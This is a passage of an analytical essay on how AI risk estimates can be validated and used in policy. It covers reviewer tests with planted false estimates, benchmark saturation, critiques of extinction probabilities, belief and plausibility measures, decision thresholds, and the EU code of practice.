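Risk modellers rely on reviewers to catch bad inputs, and Murray and colleagues tested whether they do. They replaced three of 12 probabilities with false estimates, wrote a false rationale for each of the three, and gave all 12 to one cybersecurity expert to review. He challenged all three false estimates. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risk.

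Three errors and one reviewer are too few to support that conclusion. A reviewer with only a 37% chance of catching each error would still catch all three about one time in twenty. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many of the nine genuine estimates he challenged. A reviewer who objected to six of the 12 estimates at random would include all three false ones 9% of the time, and one who objected to nine would do so 38% of the time.

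An expert may notice at once if someone changes 20% to 90% but miss a change to 35%, and a few errors of that size can distort a model that multiplies the probabilities of many steps. The test also measured whether the reviewer could spot numbers that differed from what he already believed. If the whole profession is wrong about how useful AI is to criminals, he may approve incorrect estimates and challenge accurate ones.

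Still, planting false estimates is a good idea and would take little work to extend. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers catch at least 90% of errors, a team would need to plant 29 false estimates and have reviewers catch them all. These should vary in size, and several reviewers should share them. The best place to hide them would be among the simulated experts' estimates, which a single person checked. It is much harder to stay alert through that long list than through 12 probabilities.

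A test with false estimates would also measure anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen. Murray and colleagues worry that showing reviewers a finished model draws them towards its values. They suggest having several experts build models separately and then reach a consensus, which would take more resources. In their study, one expert reviewed each model of risk without AI, and the team usually accepted the expert's proposed changes. Because each model had only one reviewer, we cannot tell how often a second would have disagreed.

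Outsiders can criticize SaferAI's methods because it has published them in detail, but they know much less about the risk assessments inside AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

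Vague commitments make validation difficult even for a willing reviewer. If a company promises to avoid "severe" risk without saying how likely or how large a harm it means, there is no estimate to check. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company has kept to its policy when the policy says "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions such as pausing development.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do, and they checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. They work for SaferAI, and their criteria follow a framework led by one of the co-authors, so a company with a different approach to safety could fairly object to the standard. But a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so unrealistic criteria can't fully explain the low scores.

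Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted developers to produce the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge them using independent information. Evaluators need this information because if they see only the developer's benchmark scores and choice of scenarios, they can check the reasoning but can't discover that a dangerous capability went untested. Participants also warned against letting one organisation help a developer build a risk model and later audit it, since the organisation would be assessing its own work.

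### Keeping a model up to date

A model that passes all these tests can still be out of date a few months later. Jackson and colleagues recommend a log that lists each assumption with its evidence and the modeller's confidence in it, so that people can see which estimates to revisit when something changes. For the cyber models, part of such a log might look like this, with invented triggers:

| Assumption | What should trigger a review |
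|---|---|
| Criminals can get unrestricted access to capable AI | Safeguards block most misuse attempts, and open systems fall far behind |
| Attackers adopt AI faster than defenders | Companies begin to fix flaws faster than criminals exploit them |
| Ransomware groups both encrypt and steal data | Most groups do only one of these |
| The hardest benchmark tasks are beyond current AI | An AI system reliably solves them |

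The third assumption has already become less secure. Murray and colleagues note that the ransomware group Cl0p, once known for both stealing and encrypting victims' data, increasingly only steals it. That changes which steps an attacker has to complete and how much damage the victim suffers, so the old numbers may describe a crime that is becoming less common.

Workshop participants generally preferred to review models after triggers, such as a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, rather than on a fixed schedule. This makes sense when change is uneven, but the modellers must then decide whether a trigger has occurred, and they may be reluctant to revise a model that took months to build. Human estimates for just one of SaferAI's scenarios took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. A sensible compromise is to set numerical triggers beforehand, with a deadline for review in case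 none occurs.

Registering predictions before an experiment also keeps modellers honest, and SaferAI hopes to do this for uplift studies. The record should include the result that would count against the model. Suppose a model predicts that AI raises novices' success at one attack step from 20% to 40%. In a trial with 50 people in each group, chance alone could reduce the observed gap from 20 percentage points to about 2, so only a gap smaller than that would be strong evidence against the prediction. With 500 people in each group, any gap below about 14 points would be strong evidence against it. Without such a rule, a modeller can call a 5-point gap a partial success whatever the size of the trial.

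Benchmarks used as key risk indicators need replacing most often. A benchmark is saturated when the best AI systems solve nearly all of its tasks, so it can no longer tell them apart. SaferAI picked Cybench and BountyBench partly because neither was saturated. Cybench scores have since risen quickly:

| Date | AI system | Cybench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 12.5% |
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 20% |
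| Late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% to 60% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Nearly 100%, with 30 attempts at each task |

Anthropic reported the last figure using an easier standard than SaferAI's. Murray and colleagues told their experts to assume that an AI system could solve a task more than nine times out of ten. A system that solves a task only one time in ten has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts. Even so, Cybench can measure little further progress. The BountyBench score that SaferAI used for late 2025 was 12.5%, from an agent that newer systems have long since overtaken.

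Once a benchmark is saturated, the risk estimate stops rising even if AI systems continue to improve. Suppose experts estimate yearly damage at $400 million when AI can solve every task in the benchmark. The model then gives $400 million for the first system that does so and for every later one, however capable. If nothing else has changed, that figure becomes a lower bound, and a regulator who didn't know about the saturation could wrongly conclude that the risk had levelled off.

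Switching to a harder benchmark doesn't solve this immediately, because the experts' estimates refer to tasks in the old benchmark. Modellers can link the two by scoring the same AI systems on both for a time, but they have to start before the old benchmark is saturated. Using several benchmarks would make the model less dependent on any one, but experts would have to make more estimates. With five levels of difficulty on each of two benchmarks, each expert would have to estimate every parameter for 25 combinations instead of five levels, so a ten-parameter model would need 250 estimates per round instead of 50. Murray and colleagues hope to avoid this by combining benchmarks into one underlying measure of capability, which would also need testing.

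Once AI can reliably solve the hardest tasks on both benchmarks, SaferAI's estimates for that level of capability will apply to the present. Modellers can then compare those estimates, including the predicted rise in double extortion, with what criminals are doing.

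## Using estimates that cannot be fully validated

Governments and companies have to decide on safeguards long before anyone can finish testing the risk estimates those decisions rely on. Some critics conclude that policymakers should ignore the least testable estimates. Others would keep them but change how experts state them, or limit which decisions depend on them.

### The case against extinction probabilities

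The best-known critics are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they start from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom for reasons that reasonable people can reject. Under this principle, a government that stops companies from releasing open AI models because of a forecast must be able to explain the forecast. They think a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that all three fail for human extinction by AI.

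A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past cases, as car insurers do. An insurer's estimate for one driver might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers it uses for comparison, which is accurate enough for setting premiums. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no comparison group, or reference class, is perfect. But they argue that those proposed for human extinction from AI, such as extinct animals or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

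A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often an impact would be large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. Some researchers estimate the computing power AGI would need by assuming it matches the human brain, but even a correct estimate would not give the chance of losing control.

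The remaining option is to rely on the personal judgement of forecasters with good records. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone's record could show which estimate to believe. For example, if a forecaster with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, we would not start preparing for them.

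They also argue that no feasible track record could show that a forecaster overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability, while the other never states one below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, we would need about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score.

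These numbers are large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between the questions obscure the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only for events with probabilities below 1%. The expected gap would reach two standard errors after about 160,000 questions under the logarithmic rule (16/0.01²) and 120,000 under the Brier rule (12/0.01²). Only 1,600 and 1,200 of those questions, respectively, would concern events with probabilities below 1%.

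Large overestimates are even easier to detect. Suppose someone assigns 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, and by the rule of three that is strong evidence against 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling such overestimates undetectable. But their point about the aliens still holds, because 300 questions about floods and coups may not test a person's judgement about AI.

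They suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict others. Putting the burden there is a reasonable political view, but it isn't evidence about whether the estimates are too high or too low.

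### Replies from forecasters and readers

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing public policy on probabilities that nobody can justify. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismissed the essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how people should revise their degrees of belief, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability.

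Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, answers Narayanan and Kapoor more directly in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, pointing out that they make forecasts too. They say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which raises the question of how much. They also write of a "negligible" risk, and people attach very different numbers to such words.

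Hickman gives the example of someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million. This person sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in 1,000 if it happened. These numbers contradict each other, because the chance of both the cyberattack and an existential catastrophe is 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated total. Hickman doesn't mention the contradiction, but it strengthens the case for using numbers, because nobody could have found it if the person had only said "very unlikely".

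Hickman also values forecasts for showing how opinion changes. The Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, while news outlets were still contradicting one another. That question had an answer within months, but when an extinction forecast rises, we have no such way to find out whether the forecasters were responding to evidence or to one another.

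One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay agreed that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether those policies should also work if the risk is high. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion. A free policy prevents 10% of the risk, and a $5 billion policy prevents 80%. If the probability of disaster is 1%, the free policy saves $0.1 billion on average and the expensive one loses $4.2 billion. If it is 20%, the free policy saves $2 billion and the expensive one saves $11 billion, after subtracting its cost. The expensive policy is better when the probability is above about 7%, so a government can't choose between them without some estimate of it.

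Policymakers need to know what effect a policy would have, and a single probability of doom doesn't tell them. A forecaster might put the risk at 2% because she expects strict regulation, but at 20% without it. If a government took the 2% as a reason not to regulate, her 20% estimate would apply instead. To be useful for policy, an estimate has to come with the policies it assumes and a second figure for the alternative.

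### Which objections apply to cyber losses

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to existential risk. Their three objections apply to narrower harms to different degrees:

| Objection | Ordinary ransomware | A $10 billion worm | Extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past cases | Thousands of attacks | One, NotPetya | None |
| No adequate theory | Attack steps are well known | Steps are known, but not how far damage spreads | No accepted theory |
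| No way to measure skill | Forecasts resolve within a year or two | Only the early steps can be scored | Only forecasts of other events can be scored |

A rule addressing any of the three harms needs a justification, including one that makes small companies pay for better security. If the risk model is published, those companies can see and dispute each assumption, which they can't do with a percentage alone.

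Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects if the questions are meaningful. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought policymakers could learn very little from it.

### Belief and plausibility

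A single probability can't show how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) considers this a serious defect when estimating existential risks, where ignorance matters more than chance. He thinks ordinary statistics often work for cyber intrusions, which are common and have traceable causes.

Lohn gives the example of a die on which we have seen three of the six faces. One has a star and two are blank. We can describe the chance of rolling a star in three ways:

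- Belief, the share of the evidence that supports a star, is 1/6, because only one face certainly has one.
- Plausibility, what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star, is 4/6, because two faces certainly don't have one.
- Probability is 1/3, if we assume that the unseen faces resemble the ones we have seen.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 exists because we don't know what is on the other three faces. The probability depends on what we assume about them. If we assumed that each unseen face was equally likely to be starred or blank, the probability would be 5/12 instead of 1/3.

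For AI, Lohn would ask experts how certain they are that a catastrophe will occur and how certain they are that it won't, and count the rest as ignorance. He calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. These examples use his figures:

| Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 25% |
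| 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 25% |
| 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |

The experts in the first two rows give the same probability, although the first claims to know everything relevant and the second almost nothing. The experts in the last two rows give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250, but they see equally little evidence for a catastrophe. They disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe, so they should discuss that evidence.

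Combining the answers of several experts is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they count the remainder as ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%, and the plausibility is 100%. If they count the remainder as evidence against a catastrophe, the weight on agreement that one will happen is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, the weight on agreement that none will is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a belief and plausibility of 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

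The combined belief can therefore be anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst prefers. Lohn admits that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that belief and plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities. He recommends these two measures mainly for thinking and communicating clearly, and would still ask for a probability.

Belief and plausibility ranges don't make validation any easier, because an expert who gives every event a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 can never be wrong. The ranges also don't settle what to do. If a $1 bet pays $4 for a star, it returns $0.67 on average when the chance of a star is 1/6 and $2.67 when it is 4/6. A gambler who knows only that range still needs a rule for dealing with ignorance. Lohn's extra questions are most useful for finding out why experts disagree and what evidence might change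 their minds.

### Intervals and bands

If an analyst gives a probability interval of 5% to 20% for each of 100 independent events, roughly 5 to 20 of them should happen. An interval of 0% to 100% always passes this test, so the scoring must also reward narrow intervals.

Intervals widen quickly when a model multiplies several of them, as with the uplift range from the laboratory trial. Even a range as wide as one in a million to one in 1,000 is useful, because it shows uncertainty that a single figure of one in 30,000 would hide.

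Analysts can also sort risks into bands, such as 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%. Wisakanto's framework for AI does this, and Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's National Risk Register, which plots categories of likelihood and impact to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. Bands suit rough evidence, but their edges can mislead. Risks of 0.9% and 1.1% fall into different bands, while 1.1% and 9% share one, even though for a $100 billion disaster the expected losses would be $1.1 billion and $9 billion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that numerical scores can also hide uncertainty, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk.

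### Comparing several models

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe largely agreed that the field needs several risk models instead of one. If models with different assumptions give similar estimates, we can be more confident in them. If the estimates differ, comparing the models can reveal which assumption matters most. Two models may also give very different estimates of total risk but rank safeguards in the same order, and that ranking may be all a decision-maker needs.

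Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging the models, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. Bayesian model averaging gives more weight to models that have predicted well. It works well for weather forecasters because they see new outcomes every day, but catastrophes are so rare that the weights hardly change. Suppose two models put the annual risk at 1% and 5% and start with equal weights. After four years without a catastrophe, their weights are 54% and 46%. The average therefore still depends mostly on the weights the analyst chose at the start.

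As with panels of experts, averaging can't remove an error that all the models share, such as the assumption that defenders never adapt. Before treating agreement as support, analysts should list the assumptions the models have in common and, for each important one, build at least one model that drops it.

### Rules that don't depend on a probability

Some rules do not require an estimate. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons instead of setting an acceptable probability of their use. Safety engineers may require that no single failure can cause a death, and an inspector can check a design against this rule without knowing how often each part fails. An AI developer could similarly make it impossible for an agent to change the settings of hospital equipment without a person's approval.

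Someone still has to test whether such a control works, and whether the person approving the changes reads them. A government can't forbid everything that might go wrong, so it also needs a rough judgement of risk to choose which harms deserve a fixed rule. But this judgement can be much less precise than an annual probability, and the rule protects people even if the risk model left out the way the harm would have happened.

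### When a rough estimate is enough

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a $100 billion loss. For a government that cares only about average costs, it is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above

$1 billion / $100 billion = 1%

How accurate a risk estimate needs to be depends on how far it is from the threshold at which the decision changes. Suppose a safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above a threshold that lies between 0.5% and 2%. Two experts who estimate the risk at 2% and 20% should both buy the safeguard despite their tenfold disagreement, whereas a fourfold disagreement between 0.5% and 2% should lead to opposite decisions.

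We can also calculate how much it is worth spending to settle a disagreement. Suppose the government thinks 0.5% and 2% are equally likely to be right. Its average estimate is 1.25%, so it buys the safeguard and gains $0.25 billion on average. If it knew the right figure, it would buy the safeguard only if that figure was 2%, gaining $1 billion half the time, or $0.5 billion on average. Research that settled the question would be worth up to $0.25 billion, the difference between the two averages. If the two estimates were 2% and 20%, the same research would be worth nothing for this decision, because the government would buy the safeguard either way.

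The threshold is also uncertain. If the safeguard prevents the loss only half the time, the threshold rises to 2%, which equals the lower estimate, so the two estimates no longer clearly support the same decision. The difference between 2% and 20% also matters when safeguards compete for money. A fully effective safeguard has a net gain of $1 billion at 2% and $19 billion at 20%, so another project with a net gain of $5 billion would rank above it at 2% and below it at 20%.

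*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. This is convincing for cheap measures. But a halt to AI development that cost $10 trillion and prevented a $100 trillion loss would be justified only if the loss had at least a 10% chance of happening, so the decision would depend on which probability estimate is right.

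The argument also weakens as people put a higher value on what humanity could lose. If they value it at $1,000 trillion, a $1 billion safeguard is worthwhile at any risk above one in a million, and nobody can validate an estimate that small. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely it is that God exists. Their objection is strongest when a policy is expensive and the case for it depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

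### Ranking, setting limits and certifying safety

Jackson and colleagues argue that a risk model can be good enough for one purpose but not for another. To rank safeguards, a model only needs to get their relative benefits right, so reviewers should focus on errors that affect some safeguards more than others.

When a regulator sets a limit on total risk, how accurate a model's estimate must be depends on how far it falls below the limit. If the limit is 1% a year and the model estimates 0.5%, the regulator needs evidence that the true risk is no more than twice the estimate. If the model estimates 0.01%, the true risk could be 100 times the estimate without changing the decision. Validators should therefore divide the limit by the estimate and check whether the evidence rules out an underestimate by more than that factor.

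The worm tree shows how demanding this is. Even if its inputs were accurate to within a factor of two, its result could be 16 times too low. The tree would therefore have to give a risk below about 0.06% to show that the true risk was below 1%, and that margin would cover only errors in the inputs.

To certify that an AI system is safe, a developer needs an upper bound on the risk that accounts for harms the risk model omits. A model that gives only a lower bound can help the developer choose what to fix first, but it can't support a claim that no serious problems remain.

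### What the EU code and developers' reports require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the most advanced AI models. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may follow it or show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The rules applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later.

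Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one part of the code, developers should often use methods that are at least "state of the art", unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. They should also model risks with state-of-the-art methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define these and that experts haven't agreed on what they are. The exemption is also hard to apply, because no method can conclusively rule out a rare catastrophe.

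Ziosi and colleagues note that the code lets developers state their estimates as a word such as "moderate", a pairing such as "unlikely" with "high impact", or ranges for both the probability and the damage in euros. Only the ranges can be compared directly with a numerical limit. The code also requires a safety margin to allow for factors such as weak testing, later improvements in capability and users who get around safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers mostly base their decisions on what an AI system can do, and often leave out the margin.

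The code requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. These estimates would be fairly easy to score, possibly within a year or two, and the EU could publish each developer's record. Good scores would show that a developer can foresee dangerous capabilities, but not that it can foresee how much harm they will do.

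Developers' risk reports in 2026 have also rated risks in words such as "low". A statement like "the risk of cyber misuse is low" could be consistent with almost any outcome, whereas a numerical estimate can at least be scored. But numbers don't guarantee a shared understanding either. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor considered that about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

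A developer could make that rating scorable by stating that its new system, with its current safeguards, has a 1% to 5% chance of enabling an attack that costs more than $100 million before the end of 2027. The developer would also have to specify who decides whether such an attack has happened. If it changed the safeguards during the period, it would need to record the date and issue a new estimate.

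Even then, regulators would learn little from one rating, so they would have to pool many. Suppose developers publish 50 such ratings for independent events, all "low", defined as 1% to 5%. If the ratings are right, between 0.5 and 2.5 of the events should happen on average. If six or more happen, the ratings were probably too low, because the chance of that many is about 4% even if every risk was 5%. If none happen, the ratings could still be right, since the chance of that is 61% if every risk was 1%.
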